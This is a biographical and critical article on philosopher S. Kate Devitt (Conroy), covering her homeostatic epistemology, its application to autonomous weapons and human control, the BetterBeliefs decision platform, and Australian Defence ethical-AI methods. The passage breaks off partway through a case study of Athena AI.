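# S. Kate Devitt (now S. Kate Conroy): from a doctorate in epistemology to defence AI ethics in Australia

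## A theory of knowledge, from the Rutgers dissertation to autonomous weapons

S. Kate Conroy is an Australian philosopher who works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence in government and the armed forces. In May 2026 she joined the federal industry department to set up the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models and advises on their risks. For most of her career she worked as S. Kate Devitt; a biography from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, gives both names. Her doctorate was in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and what justifies belief.

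The dates of her earlier posts come from her staff page at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). The dates of her later posts come from a 2026 biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and a report by ABC News (2026).

- 2001–2002: project administrator and technical writer at Accenture, on a Department of Defence project
- 2007: creator of *A Climate Affair*, an environmental podcast, through her own media company
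- 2009–2015: academic skills adviser, QUT Library
- 2017–2018: research fellow, QUT
- 2018–2021: social and ethical robotics researcher, Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the Department of Defence
- 2020–2023: Chief Scientist, Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre in Brisbane
- Before May 2026: AI safety and assurance adviser, Queensland Government
- Before May 2026 and continuing: responsible AI lead, Royal Australian Air Force, as a reservist
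- From May 2026: general manager, AI governance, Department of Industry, Science and Resources

ABC News placed the Queensland job immediately before the air force one, but the ANZSOG biography has her in both at once.

### Education

Devitt earned a first-class honours degree from the University of Melbourne in 2000, majoring in psychology and in the history and philosophy of science. She specialised in the philosophy of statistics, rationality and decision-making, which continued to interest her. In her doctoral dissertation, *Homeostatic Epistemology*, Devitt (2013) thanks her Melbourne honours adviser, Neil Thomason, for introducing her to the research that inspired many of its ideas.

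She received her PhD from Rutgers University in New Jersey and, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*, a graduate certificate in cognitive science. Ernest Sosa, a leading figure in virtue epistemology, directed her dissertation, which she finished while working at the QUT library.

### Virtue epistemology and Bayesian epistemology

Western philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. A person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. But someone can meet all three conditions by luck. Virtue epistemology is the view that knowledge is true belief reached through the believer's own competence, not by luck.

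Sosa explains the idea with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a good archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit by luck. Sosa judges beliefs the same way, and calls an apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a justified view of her own reliability. Devitt gives the example of a sailor who ducks just before the boom swings across her yacht. Her ducking shows animal knowledge, built up over many hours on the water. If she can also explain how the boat lists, steadies and lists again as it turns through the wind, she has reflective knowledge too.

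Bayesian epistemology starts from confidence. A Bayesian describes a person's state of mind with credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Rational credences obey the laws of probability, and a rational person updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the rule is:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

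The left side is the new credence in *h* after the evidence has come in. P(h), the prior, is the credence beforehand. P(e | h) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the chance of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. In one of Devitt's examples, a hunter hears sticks cracking in the woods and gives a credence of 0.4 to a raccoon, 0.4 to a squirrel and 0.2 to a deer. Then the hunter hears something scratching its way up a tree. That rules out the deer, and if a raccoon and a squirrel are equally likely to make the noise, the credence in each rises to 0.5. When the hunter glimpses a stripy tail, the credence in the raccoon rises to 1.

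The standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if a gambler's degrees of belief break them, a bookmaker can sell the gambler a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### Homeostatic epistemology

Devitt began by asking how people with limited minds and poor information manage to live well. Aristotle tied human flourishing to knowledge. Socrates doubted that anyone has certain knowledge, and if he was right, people must flourish by managing their ignorance, which is what Bayesian epistemology studies. Devitt thought that neither virtue epistemology nor Bayesian epistemology was enough on its own. A police officer starting to investigate a café robbery might consider whether a retired customer took the cash. She has never arrested a retiree for anything, so she puts her credence below 0.5 and looks more closely at the staff. If the retiree did it, her hunch was true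 and good methods produced it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knew. Virtue epistemology has no tools for grading her confidence, and Bayesian epistemology doesn't explain what separates a true hunch from knowledge.

Her solution, homeostatic epistemology, combines the two. An agent has a rational credence in a claim when reliable processes that respect the norms of probability produce it. The agent knows the claim when the rational credence meets three further conditions:

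1. **Threshold.** The credence is high enough for the agent to act as though the claim were true, and the claim is true.
2. **Coherence.** The claim fits with a good-enough set of relevant beliefs.
3. **Coordination.** That set works together with the agent's other beliefs to serve the agent's aims as a whole.

The police officer does not meet the threshold. A case that Sosa put to Devitt, who named the characters, shows what coordination adds. Pinocchio solemnly promises to meet Geppetto on the Ponte Vecchio. He forgets, but turns up at the right time anyway because he wants an ice cream. Geppetto's belief that Pinocchio would come is true, but Devitt argues that it is not knowledge, because the forgotten promise played no part in bringing Pinocchio there.

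The name comes from physiology. A body holds its temperature near 37 degrees by sweating and shivering, and its cells constantly build up and break down material. Devitt thinks minds do something similar with beliefs, assembling them into sets that support one another and splitting the sets when circumstances or goals change.

The coherence condition is her sharpest break with earlier work. Holists such as W. V. Quine picture a person's beliefs as one web, in which each belief draws support from its fit with all the rest. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected in 1994 that more coherence can mean less truth. One way to make a set of beliefs more coherent is to add a belief that explains the others, but every addition that falls short of certainty is another chance to be wrong. The philosopher Erik Olsson illustrates the point with three reports about an animal named Tweety: it is a bird, it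 cannot fly, it is a penguin. The first two sit oddly together until the third explains them. Yet all three cannot be more probable than the first two alone:

P(bird, flightless, penguin) ≤ P(bird, flightless)

Spread this over a whole mind and the perfectly coherent web is almost certain to contain falsehoods.

Devitt replies that beliefs cohere when they explain and support one another for some purpose, as the beams of a timber frame hold up a roof. Adding more consistent beliefs doesn't in itself increase coherence, just as more timber adds nothing once the roof is secure. So a belief has to fit only a limited set, which she calls choristic, from the Greek for "partition". For example, a firefighter hears on the radio that a bushfire has changed direction. From the report and what he knows of the properties in the fire's path, he infers that Farmer Bob's barn will burn. Bob believes the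 same thing because he has heard the radio and can see the fire. Each man's belief is justified by a different set, and each set serves a different goal. Partitions also explain how people can know a great deal while holding beliefs that contradict one another, as most people do.

This explains what coherence is for more convincingly than it answers the arithmetic. In the Tweety case, Devitt would keep the report that Tweety is a penguin and drop the other two, which it entails. But that belief is exactly as probable as all three together, so the smaller set carries the same risk of error. It is also unclear where one set stops and the next begins. Devitt concedes in a footnote that how the mind selects the relevant beliefs remains unknown. An engineer would need to know this to build the theory into a machine, even though a person can get by without knowing it.

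### Three machines

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) applied the theory from her dissertation to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. She was then Chief Scientist at Trusted Autonomous Systems, and wrote the chapter for an Oxford University Press book on robotic warfare. She reused passages on Sosa and on credences from the dissertation almost word for word, with small edits that turn a theory of people into instructions for designers. For example, she wrote in 2013 that it was "our goal" to revise our picture of the world as evidence came in, and in the chapter that agents "must be programmed" to do it.

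Devitt intended this work for use in Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that states make before they adopt a new weapon. Reviewers must judge, among other things, whether a weapon can tell combatants from civilians. She wanted to give them a systematic way to assess what the machine, its operators and the two as a team know.

Luck matters here because enemies deceive. In one of Devitt's cases, a soldier in a tank aims at a building that is a lawful target. The soldier's surveillance feed, reliable until now, indicates that civilians are walking past. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The soldier's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. In another case, a soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières staff helping someone and concludes that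 the person is a civilian. The soldier happens to be right, but the organisation also helps wounded fighters.

Devitt then imagines three autonomous systems. One, AS1v, is based on virtue epistemology and acts only when it knows, so its makers have to train it to a very high standard in a narrow domain. She compares it to the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires on incoming threats. The gun's computer checks whether the target is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. Devitt considers this safe because only weapons could meet such criteria, which is a strong claim to base on speed and course.

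AS2b, the Bayesian machine, acts on rational belief even where that falls short of knowledge. Devitt's example is a driverless supply vehicle that predicts how nearby objects will move, ranks possible paths by the risk of collision and keeps revising its route. It cannot know that nothing will dart out in front of it, but in a confined setting the risk may be low enough for the authorities to certify it. Human soldiers also act under uncertainty and make mistakes, but Devitt expects regulators to demand many times more competence from an armed version of such a machine, because a fault in one copy may be present in thousands.

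AS3bv combines the two approaches. A drone, for example, would rely on its credences to navigate and classify what it sees, which are low-risk acts it can continue while uncertain. Before targeting anyone with lethal intent, it would switch to the standard of reflective knowledge and have to pass further levels of checks in its own systems, with human input and control as the law of war requires.

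An illustration, with numbers that do not come from Devitt, helps to show how much that switch demands. A drone of the AS3bv type watches a road on which half the vehicles are military, so its prior credence that the next one is military is 0.5. Its sensor flags 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones. A truck comes along and the sensor flags it:

P(military | flag) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

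A credence of 0.9 is the rational response to this evidence, and the drone may act on it by following the truck or moving in for a better look. It may not fire, partly because one flagged vehicle in ten is civilian. A flag from a second sensor, equally good and fully independent, would raise the credence to about 0.99, but even that would not be enough, because reflective knowledge requires a justified view of one's own reliability. The drone would need to check whether the sensor's error rates hold on this road and in this weather, and whether half the traffic is still military. If refugees have filled the road and only one vehicle in ten is now military, a single flag supports a credence of just 0.5. If one faked signal triggered both sensors, the second flag adds no evidence. A drone that cannot check such things does not know that the truck is military, however high its credence.

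Devitt gives a similar example of her own. An armed drone normally confirms a target through its own visual system, a human operator and outside intelligence. If its communications fail, only the visual system is left. That may not be enough for knowledge, and the drone may have to abandon the mission.

As a design rule, though, "fire only on knowledge" is incomplete. Knowledge requires truth, and a drone can check the truth about a truck only by gathering more evidence. Whoever writes the software will have to replace "knowledge" with some amount of checking and some level of confidence. Devitt asks what threshold of competence would justify releasing AS3bv into combat, but does not name one. Her real-world example, the Tomahawk cruise missile, does not help much. It corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps, but humans choose its target, and it does not apply a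 stricter standard of evidence before it strikes.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and lawyers tend to discuss these weapons in terms of meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much people must understand and direct what a weapon does. Devitt draws on a version by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if she can reason it through beforehand, weigh ethical considerations and change her mind because of them.

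Devitt returns to the archer to test the idea. An expert who waits for a lull in the wind controls the shot, while a novice who shoots rashly does not, however much he wants to hit the target. If an arrow has stabilisers that steer it back to its programmed path, nobody controls it in flight, yet it does what a human intended. In another case, a child walks into a building after someone has launched a missile at it. An ordinary missile would kill the child, and people have generally accepted such deaths as terrible but not immoral. A missile that could call off its own attack would spare the child, but humans would give up some control.

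Devitt reports that Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey draw the opposite lesson and argue for a ban. International law requires an attacker to reason about necessity (whether the attack is needed), discrimination (who is a combatant) and proportionality (whether the harm to civilians is excessive). On their argument, a machine that starts an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment cannot track that reasoning or adapt when the morally relevant facts change, so its decision is not under meaningful human control.

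Devitt does not address this directly. She writes that she is not justifying the use of such weapons or a ban on them, and she sets aside the objections that death by machine is undignified and that remote operators are too distant to act morally. Her chapter still leans noticeably towards the machines. She suggests that they may come to reason about discrimination and proportionality, and perhaps one day necessity, faster and more thoroughly than people can, and writes that this advantage would be a reason to consider their use ethically justified. She also wonders whether there are decisions that humans ought not to control.

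It also answers only half of the objection. Better engineering may meet the complaint that machines cannot tell a fighter from a farmer. But proportionality involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and even if a machine had flawless credences about both, someone would still have to decide how many deaths a given advantage could justify. The story that opens Devitt's chapter shows this better than her reply does. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, recalls a little Afghan girl who herded her goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. A machine might lawfully have targeted her. The soldiers did not, though they had the relevant facts. AS3bv could pass every check, know reflectively what the girl was doing, and kill her. Devitt grants that designers need a moral framework alongside her epistemology, but her three machines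 do not include one.

Devitt's account of whether a machine can know anything starts with belief, which she treats as a state that represents how things stand and leads to action. A machine that represents the road as clear, and drives accordingly, therefore believes that the road is clear. She holds that artificial neural networks, which represent each concept as a long list of numbers, are sophisticated enough to have beliefs in this sense. She also thinks that much of what a weapon can do is "knowing how", like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and that reviewers can establish it by testing how the weapon behaves. Such testing is her answer to the worry that nobody can see why a neural network does what it does. People trust a thermometer because its readings are reliable, even though it gives no reasons for them.

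Philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness or understanding will reject this account from the start. Even those who accept it face a difficulty, because AS3bv needs reflective knowledge before it may fire, and Devitt lists consciousness, volition "and perhaps reflective knowledge" among the things that neural networks do not yet help to explain. Drawing on her dissertation, she suggests that a future weapon could acquire such knowledge from layered probabilistic models, in which general theories at the upper levels guide how the lower levels interpret the evidence. Until then, her account implies that people must supply the reflection. In her conclusion, she asks that those in control of such weapons have knowledge that is "safe, not lucky", valid in its context and open to scrutiny. To meet that standard, an operator has to understand which tests the weapon passed, how it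 fails, and whether current conditions resemble those of the tests.

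## Decision tools at Queensland University of Technology and BetterBeliefs

Several years before she wrote about weapons, Devitt built software to help farmers and companies make decisions under uncertainty. She came to this work from the QUT library, where the university says she won three Vice-Chancellor's awards. She held a teaching fellowship in 2013 and 2014, and her later research fellowship spanned environmental research, law, and mathematics and statistics.

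She later became an adjunct professor at QUT. The university gives no starting date, but she held the title by April 2024, and its robotics centre still listed her in November 2025 on the page *Adj Prof Kate Devitt*. This post is separate from an earlier one at the University of Queensland where, according to PhilPeople's *S. Kate Devitt*, she was an adjunct associate professor of human-computer interaction while she was Chief Scientist at Trusted Autonomous Systems.

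### Farm tools and the Expedia platform

Australian cotton growers had long relied on the herbicide glyphosate, but by the 2010s several weeds had evolved resistance to it. *BYGUM* (Thornby and Werth, 2015) gives the example of awnless barnyard grass, which is very common in cotton fields. From 2017 to 2019, the Cotton Research and Development Corporation funded a QUT project to map the decisions growers make over a season and identify the riskiest ones. QUT's *Agri-intelligence in Cotton Production Systems* explains that growers find these decisions hard because the outcome depends on things they don't control.

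Devitt led the work on an interactive tool for weed control. Growers could set their priorities, choose an optimistic, pessimistic or "risk calculated" strategy, and see how the choice affected their decisions when temperature and rainfall were uncertain. The three strategies resemble textbook rules from decision theory. In an invented example, a grower who sprays herbicide earns $500 a hectare if it rains and $100 if it doesn't, while one who ploughs the weeds in earns $300 either way. An optimist compares the best outcomes and sprays, while a pessimist compares the worst and ploughs. A grower who calculates the risk weights each outcome by its probability, and sprays only if the chance of rain is above 50%. Only the last rule uses credences as a Bayesian would recommend, so growers using the tool were free to reason in other ways.

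As part of a project on irrigation decisions, she also advised on how to make apps from The Yield, an agricultural start-up, easier to use and more likely to be adopted. In a 2018 article that PhilPeople summarises, she argued that farmers might reject autonomous machines because they may not trust the machines and stand to lose farming knowledge. She recommended that the agriculture industry develop its own safety and performance framework, drawing on aerospace research into how people work with machines. In 2019, with P. W. J. Baxter and G. Hamilton, she examined the ethics of using drones and other cheap surveillance technology to look for farm pests, which international guidelines did not address.

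Devitt built a platform for staff at the travel company Expedia to weigh business hypotheses against evidence. It used Bayesian statistics and was meant to reduce bias in strategic decisions. She later co-founded and led BetterBeliefs, which sold a similar platform and probably grew out of this work.

### Posting and rating on BetterBeliefs

*A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making* (2021) is the main technical account. Devitt wrote it with Tamara Pearce, Alok Chowdhury and Kerrie Mengersen, all at QUT. Mengersen is a statistician and a past president of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. The team began with a research project funded by industry and grants, and then formed a start-up.

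They wanted to keep the familiar actions of social media but change what those actions reward. Users post hypotheses, which are simple claims that a reasonable person could accept or reject, such as "dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in the cabin on domestic flights". The user adds a title, a tag, some detail and at least one piece of evidence. Each piece of evidence needs a web link, a short argument connecting it to the hypothesis, a star rating, and a label of supporting or refuting.

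Other users vote the hypothesis up or down, add their own evidence and rate each piece of evidence out of five stars. The designers considered separate ratings for credibility, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, recency and informativeness, but chose a single rating because six would have tired users. Two people who both give three stars may therefore have different faults in mind.

Hypotheses appear on screen as horses in a race. A horse moves to the right as belief in its hypothesis grows. It is pink when there is plenty of evidence, blue when there is little, and black when the evidence is mostly against the hypothesis. It stays white until several users have both voted and dealt with the evidence.

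### Degree of belief and weight of evidence

The platform calculates two scores. Degree of belief runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the votes alone. It uses a Bernoulli-Beta model, a standard Bayesian method for estimating a proportion from yes-or-no answers. The model starts with a spread of possible proportions and narrows it with each vote. If every proportion is equally likely at the start, then after *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes the estimate is:

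degree of belief = (u + 1) / (u + d + 2)

Devitt and colleagues have not published all of the platform's statistical methods, and this starting point is among the unpublished details. They have published nine rows of output from October 2018, on subjects such as aged care and mental health, and the formula reproduces the degree of belief in each row.

In one row, a hypothesis has nine upvotes and one downvote, which gives 10/12, or about 0.83. In another, a hypothesis has two upvotes and no downvotes, which gives 3/4. Rounded to one decimal place, both score 0.8. The platform also shows users a 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true proportion if the model is right. On the same assumption about the starting point, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98 for the hypothesis with ten votes and from 0.29 to 0.99 for the one with two, a difference that the score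 alone doesn't show.

The model's "degree of belief" is an estimate of the share of people like the voters who would vote for a hypothesis. Devitt and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the hypothesis is true, given what users believe, but that description is accurate only if votes are a good guide to the truth. Many of the hypotheses are proposals about what an organisation ought to do, and a user may vote for one because she likes it.

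The second score, weight of evidence, depends on how many pieces of evidence users have added, for and against, and how highly they rate them. It has no upper limit, because someone could always find more evidence. The exact formula is not public.

The platform keeps the belief and evidence scores separate. A dashboard plots belief on the horizontal axis and evidence on the vertical axis, and the decision-maker uses sliders to set a threshold for each. The thresholds sort the hypotheses into four groups.

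| Group | Belief | Evidence | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | High | High | Act on it |
| Red | High | Low | Ask for better evidence, or for less confidence |
| Amber | Low or mixed | High | Publicise the evidence, hold discussions, or ask doubters for counterevidence |
| White | Low or mixed | Low or mixed | Hold off, and look into the disagreement |

This is a looser kind of Bayesianism than the one in Devitt's dissertation. Bayes' rule determines how much evidence changes a credence, whereas on BetterBeliefs a strong piece of evidence changes the degree of belief only if people read it and vote differently. But keeping the scores separate lets a manager see where staff are confident without good reason.

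The sliders are closer to the dissertation, in which an agent knows a claim only if her credence in it is high enough to act on. Devitt and colleagues advise a low threshold for inexpensive, low-risk decisions and a higher one where a mistake would have worse consequences. The designers let the decision-maker choose the exact threshold.

The amber group has a flaw. Devitt and colleagues describe weight of evidence as a measure of how much evidence the group has considered "for or against" a hypothesis. If refuting evidence adds to the total, a hypothesis that users have rejected for good reasons could land in amber, where the first suggestion is a campaign to win people over. The colour would mislead a manager who didn't open the evidence.

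### What the scoring can and cannot correct

The scoring is best at handling ideas with few votes or little evidence. A few enthusiastic votes cannot push a hypothesis to certainty, and a popular idea with no evidence ends up in red. Asking people to look for evidence also seems to help. In *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments*, Resnick and colleagues asked online workers to judge news articles. Some searched for evidence first, some reviewed links the searchers had found, and some did neither. Both searching and reviewing reduced partisan disagreement. Searching brought the workers' judgments closest to those of journalists, and panels of sixteen or more searchers agreed with a journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did. BetterBeliefs asks its users to both search for and review evidence, although a judgment about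 an article's accuracy is easier to check than one about a ten-year strategy.

A bias the whole group shares is much harder to correct. Devitt and colleagues rely on the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, provided its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. If each of 11 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters that rises to 98%. But if a shared bias cuts each voter's chance to 40%, a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%. The credible interval still narrows as the group grows, so a large biased group looks more certain of its mistake than a small one.

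Vercammen and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, found this pattern in crowdsourced answers. Shared biases were less common than they had expected, but those that did occur grew with group size. Screening people beforehand with a short test of reflective thinking substantially improved the collective result. Devitt's team also selected participants in advance. Up to 2021, organisers invited the platform's users for their expertise, so much of its reliability may have come from the choice of users.

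Star ratings have the same weakness, because the platform gives poor evidence less weight but relies on users to decide what is poor. Devitt and colleagues suggest using software to flag people who vote without paying attention, follow the crowd, mark down evidence against their own ideas or favour their managers' suggestions. It could also spot groups acting together for political ends. Statistical methods borrowed from educational testing can identify users who rate more harshly or generously than average. But these methods can't detect the problem if everyone in a department overrates the same consultant's report, because the average rises too.

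Independence is also difficult to protect on a site where people can see how the voting is going. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* notes that people are more likely to rate content that is already getting attention. BetterBeliefs does let users register under a pseudonym, which may help staff who would hesitate to vote against a manager.

Devitt and colleagues expect the design to reduce six known biases, including overconfidence and looking only for evidence that confirms a belief. They report no trial comparing groups that used the platform with groups that did not. Their one finding comes from a single use of the platform, for which they give no participant numbers. Groups that posted many ideas and rated evidence sceptically seemed to produce more successful ideas than groups that rated it generously. They call this "purely speculative" and ask for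 experiments. The support for BetterBeliefs therefore comes from its design and from research into other crowds.

They also state that contributors must form their beliefs reliably but don't need reflective knowledge of what justifies them. In her chapter on weapons from the same year, Devitt requires reflective knowledge before a machine may fire. The contrast makes sense, since a workshop participant is only offering advice. But the decision-maker must still judge whether the group is reliable on the question at hand, which neither score can establish.

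### Fire services, defence and The Hague

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists three uses of the platform. The tool's makers supplied the descriptions, and the OECD does not vet them. In the first, Queensland Fire and Emergency Services (QFES) used BetterBeliefs to draw on its public consultation for a strategy running to 2030. The platform was one of several inputs. QFES's *Strategy 2030* (2021) mentions horizon scanning, scenario planning, community engagement and research, and the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, ran workshops and focus groups for the same strategy.

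The second was a defence project. According to the OECD entry, BetterBeliefs helped the air force, the Defence Science and Technology Group and Trusted Autonomous Systems to develop an ethical framework for AI. That work centred on a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* reports that 104 people from 45 organisations attended. DSTG records that they contributed "evidence-based hypotheses", the format the platform uses, and that the workshop produced twenty topics under five headings. This is the clearest case of Devitt's software contributing to official work on military AI. It shows that a large, mixed group could produce usable material this way, but no comparison group worked without the platform.

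The third came in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. Organisers of breakout sessions, including the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the Dutch foreign ministry, used the platform for discussions of armed drones, AI principles and ways to reduce civilian harm.

It is unclear whether the company still operates. QUT's staff page named Devitt as the company's chief executive in April 2024, but her 2026 biographies do not mention it, and the date she stepped down is not on record. The OECD still listed the platform in March 2026, though no outside user had added a case study to the entry.

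### Good Data

While these projects were under way, Devitt edited *Good Data* (2019) with Angela Daly and Monique Mann. The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published it. The editors wanted contributors to describe good data practice, whereas much writing on the digital economy criticises how governments and companies misuse data. The chapters range from data sovereignty and justice to calls for activism.

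Devitt and her BetterBeliefs colleagues cite the book when they argue that citizens, especially marginalised ones, should have more power to obtain and use data. Their platform partly provides this by letting users download the hypotheses, evidence, votes and scores. But without the formula for weight of evidence, users cannot recalculate a score they think is wrong.

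## Defence research and the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, 2018 to 2023

Devitt joined Defence's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), on 26 November 2018. She worked as a social and ethical robotics researcher in a group that studies human factors, or how people and machines work together. In 2020 she also became Chief Scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) in Brisbane, and the two posts overlapped until 2021.

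TAS opened in 2018 as Australia's first defence Cooperative Research Centre, a publicly funded partnership of government, industry and universities. According to Defence Connect, a trade publication, the federal Next Generation Technologies Fund provided an initial $50 million and the Queensland Government also contributed. Companies led the projects and owned the resulting intellectual property, while universities supplied research. In its first six years TAS delivered 23 projects, including work with Thales on mine-clearing underwater vehicles and with BAE Systems on uncrewed ground vehicles.

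Devitt studied the ethics of military AI inside an organisation whose purpose was to get it built. Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023) criticised partnerships between arms companies and researchers, and warned that students often can't tell how their work will be used.

### The Canberra workshop

Devitt's main work from the DSTG years is the report *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. She wrote it with Wing Commander Michael Gan of the air force, Robert Bolia of DSTG and Jason Scholz, then chief executive of TAS. The report grew out of the 2019 Canberra workshop. Gan recruited the workshop's military participants, and Devitt recruited the academics and scientists. The International Committee of the Red Cross, BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales also sent people.

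The organisers wanted to avoid three days of argument about killer robots, so they gave each of eight tables a different use of AI in combat, logistics, personnel or office work. A writer for Australian Defence Magazine who attended recalls one of the dilemmas, about a health-monitoring system that detects that a deployed soldier is pregnant before she knows. The question was whom the system should tell, and when.

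After every briefing, the group at each table looked for an ethical problem, searched for evidence online and posted hypotheses on BetterBeliefs. Only 56 of the 104 attendees used it. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and voted 964 times. A hypothesis went forward if it had a degree of belief above 0.8, a weight of evidence above 7, more than two pieces of evidence and more than 11 contributors. The last two requirements were demanding, since the average hypothesis had fewer than three pieces of evidence and about 11 votes. The organisers called the data "patchy".

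The organisers seeded the platform with hypotheses adapted from an engineering body's guidelines, and later combined the surviving hypotheses with published ethical frameworks and advice from DSTG, TAS and the armed forces. The final topics therefore reflect the organisers' judgement as well as the crowd's, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Under the workshop's scoring rule, refuting evidence cancelled out supporting evidence, which also answers the doubt about whether a well-refuted idea would gain weight on the platform. However, a hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides would score close to zero, much like one that nobody had researched.

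The organisers cite Bayesian epistemology and Devitt's dissertation as their reason for seeking diverse contributors and many independent judgements of the evidence. In a declaration of interests, Devitt describes the platform as "an instantiation of theories" from her thesis. She discloses that she was chief executive of the company that had licensed it from QUT a month before the workshop. Defence used it free of charge, and she promised to stay out of commercial discussions about it while working for DSTG.

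### Five headings

The report poses five questions and sorts twenty topics under them, rather than setting out a new list of principles. Participants had pointed out that existing lists could contradict one another and meant little without a method for applying them.

| Heading | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what an AI system does? | Educating personnel, the role of commanders |
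| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Effectiveness, resilience, scope, integration with other systems, transparency, stated confidence, human factors |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety, testing, misuse, supply chains, dependence on foreign suppliers, support for tactical decisions, personnel data |
| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | Recognising protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation |
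| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Explainability, accountability |

Law is the most distinctively military heading and has no equivalent in Australia's civilian AI principles. Participants suggested that software could prevent mistaken attacks by recognising a red cross or a gesture of surrender. Scholz and the ethicist Jai Galliott had already proposed "MinAI", which would give existing weapons only the added ability to recognise what they must not hit. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on its ammunition stores, so the report warns that designers must expect deception.

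The discussion of confidence comes closest to Devitt's dissertation. It concerns whether a machine that reports 65% confidence in a decision has enough information about its own limits for the number to be useful. A classifier trained only on tanks and trucks may give a confident answer about a tractor. Participants therefore wanted to know both how likely the answer was to be right and whether the machine had been trained on that kind of object. In the dissertation's terms, the likelihood is a credence, and information about the training is part of what reflective knowledge requires.

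### How a project team uses the method

The organisers developed three tools. The first is a checklist with six tasks. A team describes the military setting, explains which decisions the AI will support, and sets out how the AI will work with human operators and resist misuse. The team also names the ethical frameworks it is using, brings in experts in fields such as law and military ethics, and chooses suitable test methods. The checklist has no pass mark, so its value depends on who reads the answers.

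The second tool, a risk matrix, is used to assign work on ethical concerns. Each row records an activity, the ethical issue, the level of risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. For example, a member of a team training software to spot red crosses on hospital roofs might worry that it will miss faded ones. The team could rate the risk as high, assign an engineer to collect images of worn paint and test the software on them by June, and keep the row open until the results are in.

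This makes a concern harder to forget, but the risk column is seriously flawed because its instructions are to record the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody deals with the issue. In the report's sample row, on unjust bias, the listed benefit of fixing the bias is less risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders. A danger to civilians could score low if it posed no threat to the project. A column for harm to people outside the project would fix this.

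The third tool is for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold that the report does not specify. The contractor has to write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which covers many of the same topics as the checklist in more detail. The plan must also schedule legal and ethical tests at design milestones, explain how the contractor will supervise subcontractors, and answer the five questions in the table. Defence can use the plan to track progress and prepare for Article 36 weapons reviews. This tool has the most potential force of the three because it would be part of the contract paperwork.

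### Standing in Defence

None of the tools was official policy when the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report in February of that year. The title page carries a disclaimer that the report "does not represent an official position of Defence". iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that the checklist was still under internal review. The draft assurance plan cites an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" with four Xs in place of a document number. Defence Science and Technology Group later described the report as "a research publication".

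The Australian Department of Defence's current rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), require an identifiable official to be accountable for an AI system at every stage, and staff must document each handover. Anyone working on AI for a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible. Devitt and her co-authors had asked for much the same, but the policy's list of related documents omits their report. The policy credits Australia's civilian AI ethics framework, which the Canberra organisers had also consulted, so the resemblance may come from a shared source. There is no clear evidence that Defence adopted the method.

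With the lawyer Damian Copeland, Devitt also wrote about the wider system of rules in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (2021). They report that Australia wants to build its own military AI and has committed to reviewing every new weapon. An annex compares AI ethics frameworks.

### Athena AI

The main published case of the method in use concerns Athena AI, software that helps soldiers decide what they may attack. It looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender, then alerts the operator to people and objects that cannot be targeted. It is meant for situations that change quickly. When a targeted vehicle is driving through a town, for example, the people and buildings that a strike would endanger keep changing.

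The case study is a 2022 article, also called *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, with Tara Roberson of TAS as lead author. The project began in 2018 and made "improved ethical decision making" one of its core measures of technical performance. The team then took four steps:

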